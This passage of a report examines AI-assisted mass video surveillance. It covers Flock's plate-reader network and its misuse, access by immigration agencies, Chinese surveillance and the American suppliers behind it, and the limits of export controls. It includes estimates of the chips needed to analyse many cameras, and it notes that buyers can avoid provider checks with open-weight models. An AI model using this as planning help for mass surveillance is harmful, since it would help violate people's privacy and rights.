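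Some of the work may not need a datacenter. *StepX-Edge* (2026) describes a vision-language model with 0.9 billion parameters that fits in the memory of an ordinary phone. The model was trained to read phone screens, so it would probably do badly on a dark street. But training took about a day on 64 older GPUs, so a camera maker could afford to train a similar model on street footage. In NVIDIA's benchmark, a small computer designed for robots used the 8-billion-parameter model to check alerts from three live video streams.

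### Video that nobody can send

These estimates assume that the frames reach the chips. At 100 kilobytes a frame, 10 million frames a second come to about 8 terabits a second, which is manageable when spread across a country's networks. Getting access to the cameras is harder, because nobody has the right or the passwords to connect to all 100 million. Shops, landlords, schools and homeowners own most of them, and many record only to a local device with no outside connection.

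At the fast speed of 20 frames per second per chip, analyzing one frame every ten seconds from each of 50,000 public cameras would take 250 AI chips. These would fill a few racks, which an agency could keep in its own building. An agency with half a million chips would have about 2,000 times as many as it needed.

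## How separate cameras become one network

Software can analyse a camera's video only if the owner shares it or someone forces the owner to. In the oldest method, a detective visits nearby shops after a robbery and asks for recordings, which each owner can hand over or refuse. A court can also order an owner to produce the footage, and if a cloud company stores it, the police can take the order there. Requests and orders both work one camera at a time, and both fail if the owner has already recorded over the footage.

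Standing arrangements can let police view private cameras without asking the owner each time. Many American forces run a real-time crime centre, a control room where staff see camera feeds, plate-reader alerts and emergency calls on one map. Shops, landlords and schools can connect their own cameras to it. Some owners allow live viewing at any time, some allow it only in an emergency, and some only register their cameras so that detectives know whom to call. Atlanta's network has more than 28,000 connected cameras, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta's network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026). In Detroit, shops and petrol stations pay to join Project Green Light, which sends their video to police headquarters.

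Agencies can also buy access. According to *Watching Every Move*, by the Substack writer imfk, the FBI has sought a $36 million contract for plate-reader data covering at least 75% of US locations. A government that owns the cameras doesn't need anyone's permission, but it still has to connect them.

### Flock Safety's shared database

The largest American network belongs to Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that has leased licence-plate readers to police forces, shops and neighbourhood associations since 2017. Its cameras use solar panels and mobile connections, so it can put them on almost any road. A camera costs a customer about $3,000 a year, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). Twenty would cost a small town about $60,000 a year, less than half the roughly $131,000 in pay and benefits that Bankston and Soltani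 counted for one FBI agent.

Flock told the Post that it has more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, and that they record 20 billion plate scans a month. That is about 5,600 scans per camera per day, or about 70 a month for each of the roughly 290 million vehicles registered in the United States. Figures for police customers vary. Flock Safety's *National LPR Network* lists more than 4,800 connected agencies, while the company gave the Post a figure of 7,000 in August 2026.

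Flock's software records each car's plate number, make, colour and details such as a roof rack or bumper sticker, and stores them as text in a central database. An officer can search the database without a warrant by entering a plate number and a reason.

Sharing settings determine which cameras a search covers. By default, only the agency that pays for a camera can search its data. According to Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), an agency can open its data to one other force, to every force within a chosen distance or to its whole state. It can also join National Lookup, which lets members search for a complete plate number on one another's cameras. Shops and neighbourhood associations can send their data to the police but can't search police data. Home Depot, Lowe's and the country's largest shopping-mall owner all send theirs to the police, according to the University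 of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025).

An agency can use National Lookup only if it shares its own cameras. Joining is attractive because a town with ten cameras can search tens of thousands and gives up only exclusive use of its own. Flock told the office of US senator Ron Wyden that three-quarters of its police customers had joined by August 2025. Wyden (2025) published the figure in a letter to Langley and called on towns to reconsider their contracts.

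Officers can also put a plate on a "hot list" and receive an alert when the car passes a camera. The FBI supplies national lists, including ones for stolen vehicles and missing people. A 2024 analysis by a California police department found that Flock had misread the plate in 71% of the alerts it sent, according to the NPR report *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026). Because few cars on the road are wanted, most alerts can come from misreads even if the cameras read most plates correctly.

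### Searching for a man in a cowboy hat

Flock also sells a plain-language search of the kind that vision-language models make possible. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* gives "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" as a sample query. The tool searches video feeds as well as plate readers, can include cameras that other agencies, campuses and businesses have agreed to share, and can alert an officer when a match appears. A police employee in Elk Grove says in the company's advertising that it can cut 6,000 possible sightings of a car to three.

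Flock's FreeForm search lets police follow somebody by their clothes or tattoos, though Flock says it doesn't use facial recognition. Police have searched for people this way at least hundreds of times, according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. The queries included "heavy-set male with a black and white hat" and "person on skateboard", and some mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. Some covered many hundreds of cameras at once.

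Slashdot's *Flock is Secretly Building a Powerful New Prompt-Based AI Tool for Police* quotes a WIRED report that Flock had built a newer tool that can pick out vehicles by their movement patterns alone. The tool also has access to police case files, emergency-call logs and commercial identity records, so it can link a plate to a name, a home address and a list of relatives. Flock had told the public for years that its technology could not identify or track individuals.

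### The case for sharing, and the claims about solved crimes

Criminals drive across town boundaries, and a police force that can see only its own cameras loses them there. Langley's examples include a child sex trafficking case near Detroit that led to seven arrests, and a $12 million jewellery robbery in Denver, where the FBI and local police used Flock to find the suspects. Flock says its network also helped identify the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Brown University. These cases are plausible evidence that sharing sometimes matters a great deal, but they don't show how often, because companies publish their best cases.

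Flock says its cameras help officers investigate a million crimes a year. That figure would include cases in which an officer ran a plate, found nothing and closed the case, so it is not a count of crimes solved. If the figure is accurate, there is one investigation for every 240,000 scans.

Flock's stronger claim is that its readers are "instrumental in solving 10 percent of reported crime in the U.S." Flock employees did the study behind this claim, and two academics oversaw it. One of them, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later said that they "would have done things much differently", according to 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*.

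Better evidence comes from two criminologists who used FBI data to study 216 agencies that adopted the cameras at different times. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) reports their finding that agencies cleared 15.9% more vehicle thefts by arrest after the cameras went live. The gain is modest because police rarely solve this crime. If a force had been solving 8 of every 100 car thefts, it would now solve about 9. NPR called the study preliminary, and it covers only one type of crime. Atlanta Community Press Collective examined FBI data on a range of crimes in Atlanta, where Flock has its headquarters, and found no rise in the share solved that matched the growth of the network. One city can't settle the question, since other changes there could have hidden a benefit.

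None of this research measures the value of sharing separately from the value of the cameras. A force might solve more car thefts with its own readers and gain little from National Lookup, or the reverse.

### Officers who tracked their partners

The Post found that at least 50 officers have faced charges or accusations of misusing plate readers, 46 of them with Flock's system. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer had spied on a wife, a girlfriend, a former partner, a former partner's new partner or a woman the officer wanted to meet.

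In the worst documented case, a police chief in a small Georgia town looked up the license plates of a former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, many of them between midnight and 4 a.m. The woman had searched her home for hidden cameras and had a mechanic check her car for trackers. She learned the extent of the searches from Have I Been Flocked, a website that gathers police search logs released under public-records laws. When she applied for a restraining order, a judge refused it because she could not prove that the abuse was continuing.

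Langley argues that such cases show the safeguards working, because Flock keeps a permanent record of every search and investigators used those records to catch the officers. Fifty officers is also a tiny share of the system's 140,000 active users, but that count includes only those who were caught. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), compiled by the Institute for Justice, a civil-liberties law firm, lists more than 100 incidents, including wrongful stops as well as stalking.

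A log deters misuse only if someone reads it. Wyden's staff examined 11.4 million searches from a six-month period and found that in more than 14% of them the only stated reason was "investigation", with no case number. Checking all 11.4 million for a minute each would take about 190,000 hours. Spread over 5,000 agencies, that is about an hour and a half a week for each, so the time needed doesn't explain why so few forces audited their searches. In a recent audit in Georgia, the Hall County sheriff's office reviewed 758 searches and flagged 85, some of which it later linked to legitimate work. In another, University of Georgia police found that an IT employee had run 85 unauthorised searches, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026).

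In August 2026, a week after the Post's investigation, Flock announced that it would require a criminal case number for each search and have software check all searches for unusual activity. Both had been optional, and only about a third of agencies had used the automatic check, according to The Washington Post's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). The company also cut the default storage period from 30 days to seven. If every customer accepted the new default, the database would hold about 5 billion scans at a time instead of 20 billion. However, an agency can keep data for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves.

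These changes would have made the Georgia chief's searches harder, but perhaps not much harder. In some towns the police chief administers the system and receives its warnings. An officer can also enter the number of an unrelated case. In *Too Little, Too Late* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, calls for police to get a warrant before searching a particular vehicle's past records.

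### How immigration agents reached local cameras

Some states forbid their police to help with federal immigration enforcement, and many towns joined Flock on the understanding that their data would not be used for it. University of Washington researchers obtained search logs and sharing settings from police forces across Washington State and found that immigration agents had accessed the data in three ways.

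At least eight police forces shared their cameras directly with the US Border Patrol. Between May and August 2025, the Border Patrol also searched data from at least ten others that had never explicitly agreed to share it. Elsewhere, local officers ran searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), so ICE needed no access of its own.

Police forces and Flock disagree about how the Border Patrol got data that nobody had agreed to give it. The deputy police chief of Renton, near Seattle, told Kaste (2025) of NPR that the department had not ticked any box to admit federal agencies. A Flock spokesperson said the company had never opted an agency into sharing. Both statements could be true, because Flock had given federal agencies accounts in a pilot programme, and one of them, Customs and Border Protection, could use National Lookup. A police force that had already agreed to share with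 every member of National Lookup would have started sharing with the Border Patrol as soon as the agency joined. Flock admitted to Wyden's office that it had wrongly told customers it had no relationship with the Department of Homeland Security, and blamed "internal miscommunication". At least six forces in Washington State had no Border Patrol searches in their logs, which suggests that federal agents could not see everything.

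Flock ended the pilot and removed federal users from statewide and national searches. But local officers could still search on behalf of federal agencies, which had always been the larger gap because no setting can detect whom an officer is helping. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* counted more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. Virginia's cameras were included in nearly 3,000 immigration-related searches in 12 months, according to reporting collected in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE accessing Flock automated license plate reader cameras*, although local police there had said they would not use their systems that way. In January 2026, Florida's wildlife police were still running such searches, as 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching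 Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reported. Piedmont Exedra's *ICE taps into school security cameras to aid Trump's immigration crackdown* (2026) found that searches also reached Texas school districts' cameras.

These counts depend on officers typing their real reason for each search. Flock blocks searches of some states' cameras when the reason mentions immigration or abortion, but an officer who types "investigation" passes the filter. In New York, *Flock Favors*, by S.T.O.P. and LatinoJustice PRLDEF, found explicit entries such as "Immigration (civil/administrative)" as well as vague ones that may have concealed more such searches.

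Hot lists are another route, and they require no search. Only ICE adds entries to the FBI's "Immigration Violator" list, and an agency that selects it in a menu gets an alert whenever a listed car passes a camera. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) found that police in Sparks, Nevada, used the list while their public website named immigration enforcement as a prohibited use. Flock says ICE doesn't receive the alerts directly, but local police can pass them on.

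In May 2025 the same sharing let an officer at a Texas sheriff's office search cameras across the country, including some in Washington State, where abortion is legal. The officer gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". Langley says that the woman's family feared she was hurt, and that deputies treated her as a missing person and never investigated her for a crime. The University of Washington researchers cite later reporting that law enforcement had considered charging her. On either account, the town in Washington that owned the cameras had no say in the search.

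### Cancelled contracts and sawn-off poles

Opposition grew quickly in 2026 and came from both left and right. Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, counts 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026 (TechSpot, *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace*, 2026). Josephine County, Oregon, gave up its ten Flock readers although the sheriff said they had helped solve crimes (Battaglia, *Josephine County drops Flock cameras over privacy concerns*, 2026). In October, Alexandria, Virginia, cancelled its contract, and the council planned to debate rules for surveillance technology before buying more (Belmore, *Alexandria cancels Flock contract; license plate cameras go dark Friday*, 2026).

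Leaving a camera network can be awkward. Plymouth cancelled its contract with Flock after the cameras wrongly flagged the journalist Joel Feder. A month later Flock still would not say when it would collect the hardware, so the police chief unplugged it (Feder, 2026, *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*). Workers in an Ohio city covered their license plate readers with trash bags after officials found serious breaches of the data-sharing rules (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio city workers are covering automated license plate readers with trash bags*).

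Other people vandalized the cameras. Anderson's review of local news found cases in at least 36 states, with cameras sawn down, shot at, painted over and hit with vehicles. In Winona, Minnesota, somebody cut down and stole all eight of the city's license-plate readers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Americans are destroying license-plate cameras as surveillance backlash grows* (2026) describes suspects whom police identified from pictures taken by the cameras they were attacking. Some protesters stay within the law, such as a man in Crystal, Minnesota, who stands beside a camera and blocks its view with a sign on the end of a roof rake.

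The backlash has hurt Flock, which cut 391 jobs, 28% of its workforce, in December 2026 after growing more slowly than it expected. It has done less to shrink the network, because 214 places are under 4% of the communities that Flock says it serves. Some places listed as leaving also stay or return. In 2025 the University of Washington researchers named Berkeley, California, among cities that had cancelled or suspended their contracts, but in March 2026 the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) was reviewing proposals to add fixed cameras, private video feeds and drones to the city's existing Flock plate readers, all on one company's platform. A town that leaves protects its residents only on its own roads, since the next town's cameras still record their cars.

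### New Orleans: a private group with a watchlist

Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, owns a network that collects video from thousands of cameras hosted by homes and businesses around New Orleans. More than 200 of the cameras run live facial recognition against a watchlist that the group maintains.

A Washington Post investigation in May 2025 found that the city's police had relied on these cameras since early 2023. When the software matched a passer-by to the watchlist, an app sent the person's name and location to the phones of officers, who went to make an arrest. The cameras played a part in dozens of arrests, including those of at least four people charged only with nonviolent offences.

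A 2022 New Orleans ordinance allowed the police to use facial recognition only to look for specific suspects in violent crimes. Officers had to send a still picture to trained examiners at a state centre, and the department had to report each use to the city council. Project NOLA's alerts bypassed the examiners, and the department left the resulting arrests out of its reports to the council. Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick stopped the automatic alerts in April 2025 to check whether they complied with the law.

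The ordinance governed the police, but Project NOLA owned the system and chose whom to put on the list, so the cameras kept running after the alerts to city officers stopped. A month later, when ten men escaped from the city jail, Project NOLA spotted two of them in the French Quarter and told the state police, who caught one. Supporters can fairly cite that arrest, but it also shows that a city's rules may have little effect on a private network when another agency is willing to take its alerts.

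The New Orleans police have also used Flock. In a company webinar, officers described how its system helped them after the Bourbon Street attack on New Year's Day 2025, according to 404 Media's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters*.

### China: Skynet and Sharp Eyes

China's national government could connect cameras without having to persuade thousands of towns to share video. In the mid-2000s, its police ministry began a programme called Skynet to put cameras on city streets and connect them to police control rooms. Sharp Eyes extended the idea to villages and small towns from about 2015. Its name comes from a Mao-era slogan that the masses have sharp eyes. In some villages, residents could watch the feeds on their televisions and report what they saw. A 2015 plan from nine government bodies called for video from all important public places to be connected and shared by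 2020. A national technical standard lets equipment from different makers exchange video.

Estimates of the number of cameras in China differ by a factor of more than twenty, mostly because they count different things. Chinese state television said in 2017 that Skynet had 20 million. The research firm IHS Markit, which also counted private cameras, forecast in 2019 that the world would have a billion by the end of 2021, with about 540 million in China, or one for every 2.6 people. It estimated that in 2018 China had one camera for every 4.1 people and the United States had one for every 4.6. Most cameras in both countries therefore belong to shops, offices and housing blocks, and connecting them to the police takes an extra step.

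It is harder to establish how well the state's own cameras connect. In 2018 The New York Times described a patchwork, with police records on paper or in spreadsheets that did not match. In the city of Xiangyang, a large screen displayed jaywalkers' faces to shame them, but the pictures appeared several days late because employees were checking the matches by hand. Two years later the online magazine ChinaFile analysed about 76,000 government purchasing notices, which showed local authorities across the country ordering cameras, facial recognition and software to link them. The notices record what offices wanted to buy, and the offices may never have got the systems to work. Both sources are several years old, and the systems have probably improved since.

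Even if its cameras were perfectly connected, China would not have enough AI computing capacity to describe everything they record. At the speeds estimated earlier, describing one frame every ten seconds from each of 540 million cameras would take more than three times the capacity the country had at the end of 2025. Describing only one frame for each new person or vehicle would take between a fifth and two-fifths of that capacity.

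## How states have used commercial clouds and chips for surveillance

Governments that run camera networks need computers to store and analyse the footage, and few make these computers themselves. In the best-documented cases, they bought chips and software, or rented cloud storage, from American companies that sell similar products to banks and universities. The suppliers mostly said that they had not known what the customer was doing, or that they had obeyed the law.

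### The Urumqi computing centre

The Urumqi Cloud Computing Center opened in 2016 in the capital of Xinjiang, the western Chinese region where the government has sent around a million people, mostly from Muslim minorities, to camps and prisons. Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, built it with chips from Intel and Nvidia. According to The New York Times' *China’s Surveillance State Sucks Up Data*, published in November 2020, its computers searched surveillance video for faces and patterns of behaviour, tracked cars and monitored phones. They could connect to 10,000 video feeds and analyse 1,000 at once.

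Much of the evidence came from Sugon and the official Chinese media, which had both presented the centre as a surveillance site, according to a copy of the article in Technology Times. The centre's computer ranked 221st among the world's fastest in 2018 and, with new chips, 135th in November 2019. The newspaper could not see the machines at work because a guard turned its reporter away. There is therefore strong evidence of the centre's purpose but only weak evidence of how well it worked.

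Intel and Nvidia said they had been unaware of what they called misuse of their technology. Their claim is plausible because they sold chips to Sugon, a computer maker, and not to the police. But Sugon had advertised the centre's purpose, so either company could have found out. The chairs of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US body that monitors human rights there, wrote to both chief executives. Their letter to Nvidia, in the commission's *Chairs Ask CEOs of Intel and NVIDIA About Possible Involvement*, described Sugon as having close ties to the Chinese military.

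A thousand feeds is a small workload by current standards. At the speeds estimated earlier, five to eleven of today's datacenter chips could describe a frame every ten seconds from each of 1,000 cameras, although the Urumqi computers probably examined far more frames per camera.

### American technology in Chinese policing

Five years later, the Associated Press published a much broader investigation, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025). It drew on leaked emails and databases from a Chinese surveillance company, classified blueprints that a whistleblower took out of China, thousands of purchasing records and more than 100 interviews. It found that American companies had sold billions of dollars of technology to the Chinese police, government and surveillance firms over 25 years.

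In 2011, IBM bought i2, a program that police use to analyse connections between people. It licensed a Shanghai company, Landasoft, to sell i2 to Chinese police. Landasoft later sold its own software, which leaked emails show it had copied from i2. That software powered the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined police data on much of Xinjiang's population. The platform gave people tags such as "went on pilgrimage" and "studied abroad", and officials used the tags and a risk score to decide whom to detain. In one week of 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and the authorities detained most of them.

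IBM said it had cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, had prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and had no record of anyone selling i2 to the Xinjiang police. It called any past dealings with Chinese agencies "old, stale interactions".

Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three largest surveillance companies to add AI to camera systems, including ones in Xinjiang and Tibet, until the United States imposed sanctions. In 2019, Dell and a Chinese partner advertised a laptop with "all-race recognition". In 2022, the disk maker Seagate promoted hard drives for AI video systems that would help police "control key persons". "Key persons" is the official term for people on a blacklist. Nvidia told the agency that it does not make surveillance systems or work with police in China, and Seagate said it follows the law wherever it operates.

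Landasoft also opened accounts with Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure in 2018, hoping to sell cloud services to its police clients. AWS said the company had used its cloud very little and only briefly, and not for the Xinjiang software. Microsoft said that Landasoft had signed up through a self-service portal, which Microsoft has since closed, and that Microsoft had deleted any Landasoft data.

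Kang writes that American firms "to a large degree designed and built" the Chinese system. The evidence for this is strongest for police databases and the software that ran them, and weaker for cameras, where Chinese companies did most of the work. Engineers told the agency that officials favoured Chinese hardware but found foreign software hard to replace. The technology was also cruder than its sellers claimed. A former Xinjiang officer who checked identity cards found that cameras often misidentified people, and engineers had to fix a bug that had put hundreds of people in the high-risk category. Superiors still told officers that "computers cannot lie".

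### Gaming cards in a Xinjiang school

A more recent case involves much cheaper equipment. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the American research group C4ADS, describes a vocational school in Yanqi, Xinjiang, that ordered a "smart campus" system in October 2024 for 796,900 yuan, about $113,000. The school is run by the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and the EU have sanctioned over the persecution of Uyghurs.

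The contract lists 15 face-recognition terminals from the Chinese company Hikvision, five for the cafeteria and ten for building entrances. Each terminal can store 50,000 faces, identifies a person in under 0.2 seconds, and sends an alert with a photograph when a student breaks curfew. Ten desktop computers with Intel processors and Nvidia GeForce gaming cards do further face-recognition work.

Kondi found the contract by searching about 420,000 projects that authorities in the region had approved. The contract shows what the school ordered but not what it installed, and Kondi warns against generalising from it. Kondi quotes no reply from Intel or Nvidia. US export controls did not cover the graphics cards.

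The research firm IPVM found at least eight Chinese police projects that required chips from the American companies Nvidia and Intel for software meant to detect Uyghurs, according to Campaign for Uyghurs' *China Uyghur Analytic Projects Require Intel And NVIDIA, Intel Condemns, NVIDIA Silent*. Intel condemned this use and said it did not always control where its chips ended up. Nvidia did not respond to IPVM.

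### Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud

In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, the commander of the Israeli military's surveillance agency, Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who supported a plan to give the unit a separate, customised area within Azure. According to The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, a joint investigation with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call in August 2025, the unit then built a system that recorded millions of phone calls a day by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The system began working in 2022.

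Israel's Unit 8200 stored the recordings of calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. *A million calls an hour* (Straight Arrow News) reports that the unit kept them for about a month, and longer if it became interested in someone. *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (Arab News) reports that, according to the investigation's sources, the unit had used the calls to choose bombing targets in Gaza, and the military had used them to blackmail people, detain them or justify killing them after the fact.

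The investigation concerns sound recordings, not video, but the unit's method also makes mass video surveillance possible. The unit recorded everyone, kept the recordings and chose its targets later. Although the intelligence agency had plenty of money and skilled engineers, it preferred to rent storage rather than build its own.

Video would take far more storage than phone calls. If calls averaged three minutes, storing a million calls an hour for a month would take as much space as a month of video from about 270 to 2,100 cameras, depending on how much the unit compressed the audio. But a written log of the video would take little space, and an agency could search it like call transcripts.

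Microsoft changed its position during 2025. In May it said it believed it had kept to its human-rights commitments in Israel and Gaza, according to Lawfare. An outside review had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure to target or harm people. In August the company said Nadella had not known what kind of data the unit would store, and it opened a second outside inquiry. In September, according to Davies and Abraham (2025) in *Israel/OPT*, Microsoft told Israeli officials that the unit had violated its terms of service, and it cut off the technology behind the system.

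A cloud provider can switch off a service, as Microsoft did within weeks of deciding to, but a chip maker such as Nvidia cannot take back a chip it has sold. By then, however, the archive had been running for about three years. Microsoft's own first review had missed the problem, and its decision followed a leak to journalists. A customer with copies of its data can also move them to another provider or to its own machines. Microsoft still supplies other products to the Israeli defence ministry, according to Amnesty International.

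### The Entity List

Governments can also forbid sales. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and exporters need a licence to send them American technology. In October 2019 it added 28 Chinese organisations over abuses in Xinjiang. Twenty were government and police bodies, and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face-recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. It had added Sugon a few months earlier.

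The listing had some effect. Kang found that American sales for Chinese surveillance slowed considerably from 2019, and that Nvidia and Intel worked with the big camera companies only until the sanctions. The listing was well timed, because Chinese firms still had no good domestic replacement for Western chips and storage, as Brookings (2020) noted. But Intel kept selling Sugon lower-end chips that the ban didn't cover, and Hikvision was still supplying face-recognition terminals for schools five years after it was listed.

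A listing restricts sales to a named organisation, so it works poorly for goods that anyone can buy. A contractor in Xinjiang, for example, can buy a gaming card from a shop that has never dealt with Hikvision. The United States banned exports of police equipment to China after the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, but that ban has similar gaps, because it doesn't account for newer technology or for general products that police can also use. Raj Bhala, a professor of trade law, told the Associated Press that sales like those it described fall into "the kind of gray area that we put in exams".

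The United States bars its citizens from trading China Telecom's shares and bars the company from federal contracts, but neither measure stops American firms from selling servers to its Xinjiang subsidiary. The subsidiary runs at least four datacenters in the region and has contracts with the sanctioned Production and Construction Corps, including one worth about $1.1 million for a medical insurance platform. Kondi recommends putting both China Telecom and the subsidiary on the Entity List.

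In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its controls to affiliates of listed companies. It suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The change would not cover China Telecom's subsidiary even if it were in force, because the parent is not on the Entity List.

### Chip controls after November 2026

Chip controls depend on how powerful the chip is as well as who buys it. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for some of these chips case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters have to certify, among other things, that American buyers have enough supply and that the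 recipient has adequate security procedures. These conditions do more to protect American buyers and prevent diversion than to protect the people a customer might watch.

The controls had largely allowed Chinese companies to rent restricted chips over the internet, for example in a Malaysian datacenter. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a datacenter, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires datacenters, exporters and foreign chip factories to check who owns or controls their customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Datacenters that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence.

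"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. By the earlier estimates, that many could describe a frame every ten seconds from each of 27,000 to 60,000 cameras. If detectors near the cameras chose which frames to describe, the same chips could serve half a million cameras or more. Linked datacenters count together, but a Chinese company could still rent enough chips for a large city's cameras without reaching the limit.

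That is unsurprising, because the rule's stated targets are the training and running of advanced models that could help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It also wouldn't have affected the Azure archive, since Israel is not under a US arms embargo. Because the rule applies only to rival countries, it can't restrain surveillance by allies or by the United States itself.

### What customer checks can find

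The Megaspeed case shows how long checking a customer can take. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, sold computing to Chinese firms from datacenters in Southeast Asia, and investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In November 2026 the Treasury secretary was still complaining that Commerce had been late to impose restrictions.

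A check of this kind can identify a customer and its owners. It would probably have stopped Landasoft, which only had to fill in an online form. Microsoft would have learned nothing new from such a check on Unit 8200, whose commander had met Microsoft's chief executive. The unanswered question in that case was what the unit was storing.

How much a provider knows about that depends on what it sells:

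| Customer buys | Provider normally sees | Provider normally doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Account holder, volume of data, datacenter used, traffic in and out | Contents of the files |
| Rented chips | Number of chips, hours of use, electricity, network traffic | Which model is running, and on what pictures |
| A hosted model, paid for by the token | The pictures and questions, at least while the model processes them | Who the people are, and what the customer does with the answers |

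Contracts and privacy law account for many of the gaps in the first two rows. A cloud provider could often read the memory of its machines, but a bank or hospital would not rent from one that did. Customers can also prevent the provider from reading their data by encrypting stored files with keys that only they hold, or by using some newer chips that encrypt data during processing.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company's second inquiry examined its own business records and did not read the customer's content. Records of the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands, and of AI services, supported parts of the Guardian's account. Billing data can therefore confirm a suspicion, but it is much less likely to raise one, because it does not show whether a large volume of stored files is phone calls, medical scans or films.

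### Why video analysis looks like other work

A provider that rents out chips would struggle to tell state surveillance from other video analysis by its usage pattern alone. Raw video from thousands of cameras arrives at a steady rate day and night, far more data comes in than goes out, and the chips' video decoders are always busy. A supermarket chain watching for thieves or a city counting cars would produce the same pattern.

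Most of these signs disappear if a detector near the camera chooses which frames to send. The datacenter then receives separate images and returns a line of text for each, as it would for an online shop describing its products, possibly using the same model. Traffic also varies over the day much as a shopping site's does, with more pictures sent when more people are about.

The provider of a hosted model receives the pictures and could notice that thousands of them come from the same fixed viewpoints. But it wouldn't know whether a search for a man in a red jacket came from a detective with a warrant or from a secret police force looking for a protester. The model maker's contract determines whether such a search is forbidden. A customer who expects a refusal can instead rent chips and run an open-weight model, the arrangement in the second row of the table.

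The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or posts, because the Commerce Department thinks they do not pose the same threat. To apply the exemption, a provider has to decide which customers are running recommenders. Unless it can inspect their work, it will have to rely largely on what they tell it and what kind of business they are in.

### Domestic chips, older chips and cameras that need neither

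China's government has pushed its agencies towards domestic technology for more than a decade. The Xinjiang documents from 2024 and 2025 show a growing preference for Huawei, Inspur and other Chinese suppliers, and some require Chinese products such as Kylin, an alternative to Windows. Others still call for compatibility with Nvidia, Intel, Dell or Microsoft. Kondi suggests this is because new systems have to work with old Western ones, and because officials may expect the rules to loosen and may count on smuggling.

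Domestic chips are an imperfect substitute because they are scarce, and an agency that wants to describe every camera's video has to compete for them with Chinese AI companies. Chinese firms have also planned to use restricted American chips. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg found plans for 39 datacenters in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai that would use more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The documents did not explain how the companies would get the chips, and they do not show that any were delivered or were meant for surveillance. One of the projects would lease its servers to a company that sells computing.

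Older and weaker chips are enough for much of the work. At the speed of the most cautious model in the VESSI experiment, one high-end consumer graphics card could answer a yes-or-no question about one frame every ten seconds from each of nearly 70 cameras. The model would make many mistakes, but the police in Xinjiang acted on unreliable results for years.

Face recognition at a door needs even less computing power. The Yanqi terminals match faces on the device, so the school could still tell who had missed curfew without its datacenter, cloud account or American graphics cards. Chip controls mainly affect the most demanding kind of surveillance, in which large models describe video from millions of cameras so that officials can search it in plain language. To stop the Yanqi system, controls would have to cover the chips in ordinary gaming computers and door-entry terminals, and China makes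 many of those terminals itself.

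## What surveillance does to crime, protest and speech

Police forces buy surveillance systems mostly to prevent and solve crime. Some governments also buy them to keep people from protesting. Researchers have studied ordinary cameras and crime for 40 years, but they know much less about plate readers and face recognition. The main studies cover systems that police had installed by 2023, before most forces could search video with plain-language queries.

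### Ordinary cameras

*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh, Farrington and Thomas, 2019) pooled 76 studies, including 34 from Britain and 24 from the United States. Crime fell by 13% in places with cameras compared with places without them, according to *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (2015, updated 2021), a research summary from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. The effect varied a great deal by place and type of crime.

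| Place or type of crime | Studies | Change with cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Car parks | 8 | 37% fall |
| Residential areas | 16 | 12% fall |
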